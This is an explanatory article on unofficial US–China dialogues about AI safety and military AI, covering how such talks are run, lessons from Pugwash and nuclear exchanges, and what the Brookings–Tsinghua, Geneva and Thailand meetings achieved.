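# US–China dialogues on AI safety: unofficial talks between researchers and their results

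## What a track-two dialogue is, and what such talks did for nuclear arms control

US–China dialogues on AI safety are meetings at which Chinese and Western researchers, former officials and company staff discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most are unofficial, meaning the participants do not speak for their governments. The first began in 2019, and more followed from 2023 on. Their best-known product is a short list of "red lines", things that no AI system should ever do, which scientists from both sides signed in Beijing in 2024. Official talks have been rarer. The two governments met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no other formal round in the next two years, according to Xiao (2026) in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should work together on AI safety").

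Diplomats classify dialogues by who attends. Track one means official talks between governments. Track two means unofficial talks between people who do not represent their governments, though some advise officials. In track 1.5, officials join in a private capacity, alongside people from outside government. Santoro (2022) acknowledges in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that use of these terms varies. A typical track 1.5 event was the eleventh China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue in Beijing. Pacific Forum (2019), the American institute that co-ran the series, reports that some 80 experts, officials and military officers attended, all in their private capacity and off the record.

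Official and unofficial roles are harder to separate on the Chinese side. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds large AI models and is funded by the central and city governments. Such ties limit what participants can say and affect how foreigners interpret it, but presumably also give those participants easier access to decision-makers.

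Guest and colleagues give two reasons for focusing on these two countries: both are among the leaders in building powerful AI, and their relations are so strained that cooperation on safety is unlikely to start by itself. Some Chinese writers go further. In 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China summarised an argument that only China and the US have the resources and convening power to bring other countries into an effective system of rules. Researchers in the two countries already work together a good deal. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese presidents first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023.

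### How organisers run an AI safety dialogue

The IAPS study is the fullest guide to the procedure. Its advice is sensible, but nobody had tested it on AI when the study appeared on 31 October 2023, because the practice it describes had barely begun. Guest and colleagues drew instead on earlier meetings (the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a set of East–West workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019), on two handbooks by track-two practitioners, and on their own experience. They concede that the handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts and that they themselves had run few track-two events.

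A dialogue needs a convener and a funder, and both should look neutral, because suspicion of the sponsor spreads to everyone who attends. Pugwash learned this from its first patron, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton. Many Americans came to see his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet, and the organisers broke with him as the series entered its third year (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). Funding was then tight for the American branch, which estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year but in most years got by on about half of that, according to figures quoted by Karnofsky (2019) in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

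Guest and colleagues want participants to be mainly people with a technical background who will think beyond their government's position and who have good connections to the institutions the dialogue hopes to influence. Xu and Sun (2024) complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in early track-two talks on AI were foreign-policy and military people, and few were scientists or company staff. Participants from third countries can make a meeting feel less adversarial, but they can also tilt it towards the US, because seven of the ten countries that publish the most AI research are clear American allies, and the other three are the US, China and India. Organisers of a recurring series must also choose between inviting the same people, who come to trust one another, and inviting new ones, who bring more people into the dialogue.

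The talks should be held somewhere neutral, comfortable and easy to enter. The study gives Singapore and Switzerland as examples. Visa trouble kept some scientists away from the Pugwash conferences. Shared meals and excursions matter because participants do much of their frank talking there.

The organisers then set the rules, usually including the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues are less sure about hiding attendees' names, and suggest naming only those who benefit from being named. Secrecy protects people from attack at home, but it also denies them credit and makes any published result easier to ignore. Participants may also need to agree not to share technical details of how to build stronger systems, a risk that IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* discusses separately.

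Organisers need to prepare for language differences even when everyone speaks English, because some AI safety terms have slightly different meanings in Chinese. The study recommends interpreters who know machine learning, and glossaries that experts from both sides write together. It also suggests concrete policies that participants could discuss: licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, and the tracking of large clusters of computing power. Papers on such proposals give participants something to argue about. Guest and colleagues caution that participants should feel they are shaping the result, and will not if the organisers arrive with the answer.

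During the sessions, a facilitator supplies facts, points out when people are talking past one another, and comments on how the meeting is going. The study retells a case from Peter Jones, a veteran of such talks. Two groups were deadlocked, each waiting for the other to move first. Each thought its own side's politics were messy and the other side's orderly, and pointing this out was enough to break the deadlock. A small group drawn from the delegations may also make progress when the full group is stuck. Jones imagines this happening among Indian and Pakistani submariners, who share a profession.

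Many dialogues end with a joint text, which can be public even when the talks are private. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing and lists everyone in both delegations. The main argument for publishing is that each country may hold back on safety because it assumes the other will not bother, and a text with names from both sides weakens that assumption, at least as far as experts are concerned.

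After a dialogue, participants go home and brief their employers, ministries or former colleagues. Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from these private conversations. Outsiders see less of this step than of any other. It is also risky for participants, because officials may think they are conducting foreign policy without authorization.

### How talks might change policy, and what would show it

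Officials often doubt that track-two talks matter. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that he has met this scepticism both inside government and since leaving it. Answering it requires a claim about the talks that could be proved false.

In a long case study of Pugwash, published on the Effective Altruism Forum and revised in December 2022, the researcher Rani distinguishes two accounts of how track-two talks help. The first is that people who know their government's worries but don't have to defend its position can invent policies that negotiators could not. The second is that repeated meetings build trust and spread information, so each side has more faith in the other's promises. Rani breaks these accounts into smaller claims and tests whether the talks produce new solutions, whether participants change their minds and would have done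 so anyway, and whether their ideas reach governments and alter decisions.

Counting how often relations improved after a dialogue shows little about whether the dialogue helped, because talks tend to happen when relations are already improving. The table lists four ways a dialogue might matter, the evidence that would support each, and the rival explanation to rule out.

| Route to influence | Evidence for it | Rival explanation |
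|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Both sides' later documents define a term alike, where earlier ones did not | Both took the definition from somewhere else |
| Tested proposals | A proposal changes in the talks, and the changed version turns up in an official text | One side arrived with it finished, or governments were drafting it already |
| Personal contacts | Participants reach each other between meetings, above all when relations are bad | They knew each other anyway, or officials had a channel of their own |
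| Ideas carried to officials | Minutes, memos or memoirs trace an official's view back to a participant | The official heard the idea elsewhere, or had other reasons to act |

Of these, shared vocabulary is the easiest to check. Guest and colleagues cite Wheeler's *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014) for the view that writing a shared glossary helped American and Chinese experts cooperate on nuclear security. Expert exchanges on AI have also clarified terms, reviewed case studies and run simulations, according to an article on the website China-US Focus. But a glossary is far from a treaty, and supporters of track two usually cite a bigger example.

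### Pugwash and the arms-control treaties

In March 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test, Castle Bravo, was far more powerful than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. One crewman died. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers issued a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the US, the Soviet Union and China, met as individuals at Eaton's estate in the Canadian village of Pugwash. According to Kraft and colleagues, the participants wanted to influence governments, give scientists a channel to one another and educate the public. The conferences continue today and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

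Admirers credit Pugwash with a part in the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground, the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Karnofsky, summarising a review by the historian Paul Rubinson, notes that people closely involved in the 1963 and 1972 negotiations gave Pugwash direct credit. He also reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, the conferences' long-time organiser, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial to his views on nuclear weapons. Such testimony is useful evidence, though a statesman can easily be generous with thanks after the event.

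There are at least two other explanations for the test ban. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*, points to a magazine editor, Norman Cousins, who twice visited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev as President Kennedy's emissary in 1962–63, when the negotiations had stalled. Pietrobon used secret White House recordings to reconstruct his role. This was also unofficial diplomacy, but of a different kind, with one man carrying messages for a president. Wittner, in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, stresses the growing public alarm of the 1950s and early 1960s. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist von Hippel (2025) told a Pugwash meeting that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. If he is right, one cannot neatly divide the credit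 between the scientists and the protesters.

Researchers have studied the missile-defence case most carefully. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower only two sites with missiles that could shoot down incoming warheads, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one. American scientists had two reasons for limiting these defences. The cheapest response to a missile shield is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it, which speeds up the arms race. A shield also works better against the weakened retaliation of an enemy that has already been hit than against a full attack, so in a crisis each side has a motive to strike first.

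According to the case for Pugwash, American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists of this argument, the Soviet scientists took it to their leaders, and the leaders therefore agreed to the limits. Most of the evidence comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) used Soviet archives.

There is good evidence that minds changed. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change. These side meetings mattered more than the big conferences, but the conferences had made them possible. Pugwash worked as a route for personal contact between scientists from the two countries, who in 1957 had almost no other way to talk about security.

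Track-two dialogue does much worse as a source of new proposals. Rani found no evidence in this case that the talks generated policy. The Americans brought an argument they had already worked out at home.

It is uncertain whether Soviet scientists passed the argument on to the Kremlin. They had access to political leaders, and the state was paying attention. Leaders noticed when a leading scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference in 1967, and Soviet officials sat in on a smaller bilateral meeting that December. Yet very little direct evidence survives of scientists pressing the case on leaders. Soviet leaders did later use the American reasoning, but they may simply have been choosing terms that Washington would understand. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, single out as especially valuable a 1972 report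 by the head of the Soviet group, but he wrote it to justify continued government support and so had good reason to make the conferences sound useful.

The leaders may not have needed persuading. They wanted an arms-control success, and they may have concluded that the technology did not work, in which case they gave up nothing. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' worries tipped the decision or made no difference, but still calls the treaty an example of a big win for track two. One commenter on the study noticed the tension between these two claims and asked for numerical probabilities. Another, a doctoral student writing on the 1972 agreements, pointed out that the treaty also took formal negotiations and a private channel between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, and worried that a famous success is unrepresentative. Rani replies that the study estimates how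 much track two can achieve at its best, and that a few large wins may account for most of its value. That is fair, but it leaves open how often an ordinary dialogue achieves anything.

Historians broadly accept that Pugwash opened a channel where hardly any existed and that some participants changed their views. Kraft and colleagues say it arguably shaped the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. Its influence is hard to establish partly because many of the sources remain classified. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, also points to the privacy of the meetings and the complicated mix of national groups.

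People also disagree about whose interests Pugwash served. Critics in the US called it a communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served the West. China's government controlled its delegation to pursue state interests, breaking the norm that scientists attend as individuals. The US government also imposed limits. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the US arms-control agency to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. The historian Lodovica Clavarino, a contributor to Evangelista's forum, sensibly concludes that scientists and governments can influence each other.

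### American and Chinese nuclear scientists

Scientific ties between the US and China ended abruptly after the revolution of 1949, according to a history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). China built its bomb without American contact and, after the late 1950s, without Soviet help. Talks on nuclear arms began only in the late 1980s. In one series, scientists from the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, met Chinese colleagues led by Zhu Guangya, a leader of China's weapons programme. The historian Zuoyue Wang describes these talks in *Controlled Exchanges*.

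According to a Carnegie Endowment event page (2011), the US–China nuclear dialogues, official and unofficial, proved their importance during the negotiation of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1994–96 and at the 1995 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is the strongest claim made for the dialogues as a whole. Determining how much credit the scientists deserve would require Chinese records comparable to those Evangelista read in Moscow.

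The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s went beyond talks to include training and site visits. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces them to July 1994, when a State Department official asked the Department of Energy, which runs America's weapons laboratories, to set up scientific contacts. They were not strictly track two, because a government commissioned them and weapons laboratories carried them out. The Americans taught methods for keeping count of bomb material and for monitoring arms-control agreements. In return, according to an account on the website of AFSA, the American diplomats' association, US visitors saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, and what they learned about the test tunnels later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese explosions.

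In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox alleged that China was using the exchanges to steal nuclear secrets, and the programme ended, as Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports. China denied the charge, and American non-proliferation experts doubted it, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence from the American laboratory side and so hardly neutral, insists that elaborate controls had governed every contact from the start and that the benefits were only beginning to arrive. The programme ended because of an accusation made in a hostile political climate, not because anyone had weighed its benefits against any leaks. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing that the two countries should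 resume the exchanges, starting with less sensitive work.

Official nuclear talks were just as fragile. The two militaries held a first nuclear dialogue in Washington in 2008, but China broke it off over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to another article on China-US Focus. When the Obama administration wanted to discuss strategic stability in 2010, the discussion moved to the track-two and track 1.5 meetings that were still running, where it continued without becoming a negotiation. Pacific Forum's *US-China Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* records that early in the first Trump presidency, American participants were still lamenting Beijing's refusal to hold an official nuclear dialogue.

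Wheeler, who assessed these channels for a study that Congress had ordered, concluded that they were worth continuing but that one should not expect too much of them. He judged them by whether they helped Americans understand China's nuclear intentions, and two decades of US–China nuclear talks did reasonably well by that modest standard. Santoro holds them to a stricter one. He thinks unofficial talks should work towards an official dialogue and then support it, but never replace it. The talks had mostly failed by that standard, though it was Beijing that refused an official dialogue, and the participants could not have overruled that decision.

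### The AI dialogues, by date

- 2019: The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing begin closed talks on AI and national security. Their organisers, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), put the talks' survival down to mutual interest, not mutual trust.
- October 2023: Senior Chinese and Western AI scientists hold the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).
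- March 2024: IDAIS participants sign the red lines in Beijing.
- May 2024: The two governments hold their first official AI talks, in Geneva. At about the same time, American and Chinese experts meet unofficially in Thailand, as described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).
- From September 2024: IDAIS issues further statements from Venice, Shanghai and London.
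- Spring 2026: An American group travels to China to discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* recounts the trip.
- May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: The two governments announce that dialogue, together with a channel for reporting AI incidents.

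## Closed talks on military AI and on frontier models

The longest-running of the AI dialogues, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), deals with military AI, a subject on which governments reveal little. CISS had been studying AI's effect on national security since 2018, according to Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*. After CISS held a session on AI at its annual peace forum in July 2019, Brookings staff approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, about starting a dialogue. The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account at a public event in January 2025. The transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), is the fullest account of how the dialogue works.

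Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said at the same event that he had feared each country would build up military AI because the other was doing so, and that they would end up in a war neither wanted. Around 2018, people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, and AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, had shown how fast the technology was moving. Meserole also believed that rules on nuclear weapons had begun between the United States and the Soviet Union and then spread, so talks between two countries seemed a better place to start than a global forum.

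The teams had met nine times by February 2024 and eleven times by January 2025. By June 2026 the total was 14, or about two rounds a year, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The teams meet in third countries, and met online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, funded the talks. Forrest spoke at the close of the twelfth round and wants armies to adopt the slogan "no harm to citizens".

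### Who attends and how they work

In January 2025 Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, led the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese side. Most are scholars of international relations, but the list also includes a military lawyer, an engineer and two retired senior colonels from China's National Defense University. The list ends with a note that a few important members prefer not to be identified.

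Nearly 40 people took part in the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force co-chaired one session and an employee of the American AI company Anthropic chaired another. Xu and Sun had complained a year earlier that few company staff attended such talks.

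For the first few years the organisers published nothing. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thinks the most useful memos described how AI systems fail, because they showed each side that the other knew the dangers, which left less excuse for skipping safety checks. He says the teams were able to rebut people who wanted to rush, but he gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

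The teams also work through imaginary crises, many of them written by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The first scenarios were simple, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by accident or AI-generated disinformation spreading, but even that first set included nuclear use. Schneider made sure nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The delegations also took turns choosing the scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed which dangers each side worried about most.

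One Chinese player, the cybersecurity specialist Lu Chuanying, concluded that AI would give commanders better information faster but also add uncertainties that could escalate a conflict. Retired officers playing a game are under much less pressure than commanders in a real crisis, so the games are better evidence of what the two sides fear than of how they would behave.

The work on definitions is the best documented. CISS reported in 2024 that it had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and that 25 had achieved "joint interpretation". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* gives a more modest account, in which the teams compared the definitions that their own governments' agencies had published and deliberately did not look for a common one. The first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". In August 2024, Brookings and CISS published the results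 as two parallel glossaries, one by each country's experts. Xiao found it encouraging that the five official nuclear powers had needed ten years to produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms.

Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, defends the parallel approach. She said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it wanted to learn why the two sides understood the phrase differently, not just agree on wording. This makes sense, because two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. But it also means that the glossaries are not evidence that the two countries now share a vocabulary. The comparison was also uneven. Schneider noted that Washington had published its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for Chinese equivalents.

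The two teams also differed over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking across tasks. Ryan Hass, who moderated the 2025 event, had found the Chinese participants more doubtful that AGI would come soon, or at all. Dong offered a philosophical explanation and a commercial one: Chinese start-ups have to earn money quickly, while American ones can afford speculative research. Lu doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI, whereas Xiao said that Chinese experts argued fiercely about it. Chinese companies have since become more vocal about AGI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, two leading Chinese AI developers, had recently discussed it in public.

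Members of the two delegations have also published together. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts the crisis, the military system acts, the action causes harm, and the harmed country responds, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons that can also fail. Sisson wants the two governments to agree first on a method for deciding which causes to regulate. They could rank causes by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of foreseeable crises, or by how close the technology is to deployment. All three methods are weak, and the first requires probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

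In a reply published with the paper, Kahl raised the harder problem that it is very difficult to tell from outside whether a drone or satellite uses AI, and the same software may run on military and civilian networks. Inspectors who looked closely enough to find out could expose military secrets. Kahl therefore favours steps that need little inspection, such as a shared list of types of failure and advance notice of exercises with drone swarms. Lu had been more hopeful in 2025. He said that talks on how states should behave in cyberspace had led countries to accuse one another of breaking norms that nobody could verify, but that AI safety was more technical and offered more common ground. They may both be right, because two countries can agree on how to test an AI model even if neither can see where the other's military has installed one.

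### Why the dialogue has lasted

The organisers credit mutual interest rather than trust. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, described that interest in a podcast Brookings published in July 2026. He said both governments worry that AI could draw them into an unintended war and that terrorists or criminals will use it for cyber or biological attacks. He also stressed that governments can completely disown whatever the experts produce. Hass, speaking with him, described the progress as jagged, with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing before the talks suddenly become more productive.

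This differs in emphasis from what participants had said 18 months earlier. At that time, Meserole spoke of a "high trust environment", and Xiao thought the experts had built mutual trust, although each new round of sanctions made it harder to meet. Both accounts can be true if a few dozen people came to trust one another while their governments did not.

Mutual interest does not fully explain why the unofficial dialogue lasted. The two governments had the same interest in official talks, but those lapsed after one round. The unofficial dialogue was easier to keep going because it had a patient donor and committed neither government to anything. Xiao and Zhu, experts at CISS, had also recognised how difficult their subject was and thought agreement might be easier on AI's place in society than on military security.

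### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the statement on nuclear weapons before.

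The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems and intelligence analysis that inform that decision. It does not define human control or provide any way to verify it. The sentence does not mention AI, though the paragraph around it is about AI.

People who cite the statement tend to broaden it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes it as an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. In 2026, Sun Chenghao of CISS described it as a principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control, though he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications systems is unrealistic. In his reply to Sisson, Sun also warned that a person officially in control of a weapon may do no more than approve what the machine recommends. A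 government could satisfy the Lima sentence with this kind of control.

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had reached a very similar position at least seven months before the summit. In April 2024 Brookings reported their common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS summarised the consensus from nine rounds of talks that same month, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

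Several people connected with the dialogue have since claimed credit. At the January 2025 event, Kahl said that the experts had agreed on the principle and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not say that one led to the other. Brookings lists agreement on human control of nuclear decisions among the dialogue's contributions. Forrest, the donor, went furthest and traced the leaders' progress to the publication of "a common glossary". His claim is the least convincing, because the glossaries were separate, they had come out only three months earlier, and their first six terms were not specific to nuclear weapons.

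The White House readout instead presented the AI passage as building on the governments' dialogue and on the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's United Nations resolutions. Sun, a member of the Chinese team, would have reason to claim credit, but his 2026 account moves directly from the official talks in Geneva to the leaders' consensus and does not say that the experts brought it about.

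In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, the United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", so it did not need persuading. China's position changed in Lima. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before. If the dialogue mattered, it either helped to change minds in Beijing or showed the Americans that Beijing would accept such a statement.

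Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the dialogue had influence. The experts' wording was close to the leaders', and Kahl had worked with the people who prepared the summit. But as a former Pentagon official, he would also have known what his old colleagues wanted from China and could have brought their idea into the talks. The governments also had their own channel, and Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that they had taken up nuclear command and control themselves in 2024. China may also never have objected to the principle and simply waited for a summit at which to announce it.

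No published memo, minutes or memoir traces the Chinese decision to a participant in the dialogue. The experts agreed before the leaders did, but the record does not show that one agreement caused the other. The most plausible claim is that the dialogue gave Washington early evidence that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle. As in the missile-defence case, evidence is missing on whether the experts influenced their own leaders.

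A future case may be easier to judge, because members of both teams have now published proposals for the next step, which historians can compare with any later official text that contains similar ideas. Kahl wants each country to promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications. Sun wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and would extend it to other strategic weapons after experts have discussed which ones.

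### Company staff in Geneva, 2023

Most of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks were about weapons. Separate meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 were about the most advanced general-purpose models. The Financial Times made them public in January 2024. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of that report, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. Cohere is Canadian, though press accounts tend to describe all three companies as American.

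The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that he had wanted to highlight the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities of AI models used across the world. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, the big Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. DailyAI reports that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. One negotiator said that White House, British and Chinese officials had heard about the meetings beforehand.

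Participants said they had discussed the technology's risks and encouraged more investment in safety research. One source told the Financial Times that nobody could set international safety standards without an agreement among this group, and that others would find it easier to join once the group had agreed. That is hard to believe, because the Chinese companies that would have to apply a standard were not there. OpenAI and Anthropic could describe how they tested their own models and could change their methods. The Chinese participants were academics and people from state bodies, who might carry a message to Beijing.

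The participants planned to hold more meetings and focus on technical proposals for keeping AI systems in line with each society's laws and culture. Press accounts mention no agreed text, and they do not report what the Chinese side said about particular risks or whether any company acted differently afterwards.

The disclosure hurt the companies politically. The Virginia Star, a conservative American news site, ran the story under the headline *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). Headlines like this give companies a reason to avoid such meetings, or to attend openly from the start.

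### Weapons testing and the talks in Thailand

The US–China talks held in Thailand in May 2024 appear to belong to a separate series from the Brookings talks, one that began covering AI in about 2018. Most of what is known comes from two Americans who spoke to DefenseScoop beforehand, on condition that it publish nothing until the meeting was over. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who did not want to be named.

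When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the group was drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalls that the two sides talked past each other until they put their definitions in writing. For example, where the Americans wrote "system", the Chinese text might use a word that translates as "platform".

The group then moved from definitions to testing, and one of its role-plays shows why. One imaginary country's weapon kills another's pilot because of a fault in the weapon's algorithm, and the owner says it was an accident. The players soon realised that rivals such as the US and China would not believe such a claim from each other. It becomes credible only if the owner tested the weapon thoroughly beforehand and was open about how. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine the wreckage, so the experts worked on standards for a national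 investigation that a rival could trust. The owner would also have to keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

The unnamed official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had come to discuss broad principles and realized they would need to go into detail. No Chinese participant confirms this account in the article. An outside analyst for China-US Focus supported the approach, expecting the most productive talks on military AI to be unofficial ones about practice.

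Some exchanges were unpleasant. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75%. The astonished Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25% risk of an accident, and he asked in return whether the result would be one dead American. He may have been joking. The unnamed official also assumes that someone at every meeting is there to gather intelligence, but does not mind, because an intelligence report would get the Americans' message to Beijing faster.

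The Americans had hoped to finish the testing standards in Thailand. That December, experts from the US, China, India and Europe completed a white paper listing 22 practices for testing military AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes it in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) as the result of nearly two years of unofficial talks. The summary does not mention Thailand, but the white paper probably came from the same series of talks, because the subject and timing fit and it recommends standards for investigating serious incidents.

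Some of the 22 practices are quite specific. Testers should work under conditions as close as possible to real use and keep testing throughout a system's life. They should identify catastrophic errors in advance, above all in strategic command systems, and pay special attention to the known weaknesses of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. States should publish parts of their testing procedures, but they need only "consider" which practices might form the basis of a binding agreement. The white paper binds neither military, but outsiders can compare it with any testing rules that the two militaries publish later.

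A participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that without track-two dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023, which produced the agreement to hold official AI talks. Officials must feel comfortable with a complicated subject, the participant said, before they recommend it to their leaders. The dialogues could have had this effect, since the American team briefed Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to do so again afterwards, and participants also talk informally to former colleagues. But the participant is anonymous, has a stake in the talks, and does not identify an official whose view changed or say which dialogue mattered. AI could also have reached the agenda without the dialogues, because ChatGPT had come out a year before the summit.

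### The other dialogues, and what outsiders cannot see

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 track-two dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel, who does not list them. The total covers dialogues with other Western countries as well as the US. CISS, for example, also runs a series with Europeans that has held at least four rounds. It is unclear whether the total includes broader talks, such as the digital economy dialogue, which discusses AI alongside semiconductors and mobile networks. The total also doesn't show how many people are involved, since the same experts may attend several series.

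Xiao agrees that the number of dialogues is growing but reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer opportunities to meet directly. Some worry that taking part could harm their employers or make it harder to travel later. More dialogues may therefore be competing for the few people still willing and able to go.

Participants may also be too optimistic about what their talks can lead to. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials rated only two as more likely than not to yield progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about almost every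 topic. The survey is too small to settle which group is right, and Kimmel found the respondents largely through his own contacts. Years of failed negotiations may also have made the former officials too pessimistic. Still, their doubts are a reason to be cautious about participants' judgments of their own influence.

Outsiders have little to check those judgements against. They see what the experts agreed on but rarely the proposals that failed, so they cannot work out a success rate. When a Chinese scholar accepts human control of nuclear weapons, outsiders do not know whether the scholar is giving a personal opinion or has official permission. The unnamed members of the CISS team might be the ones with the best access to Chinese leaders, or junior staff who fear for their careers.

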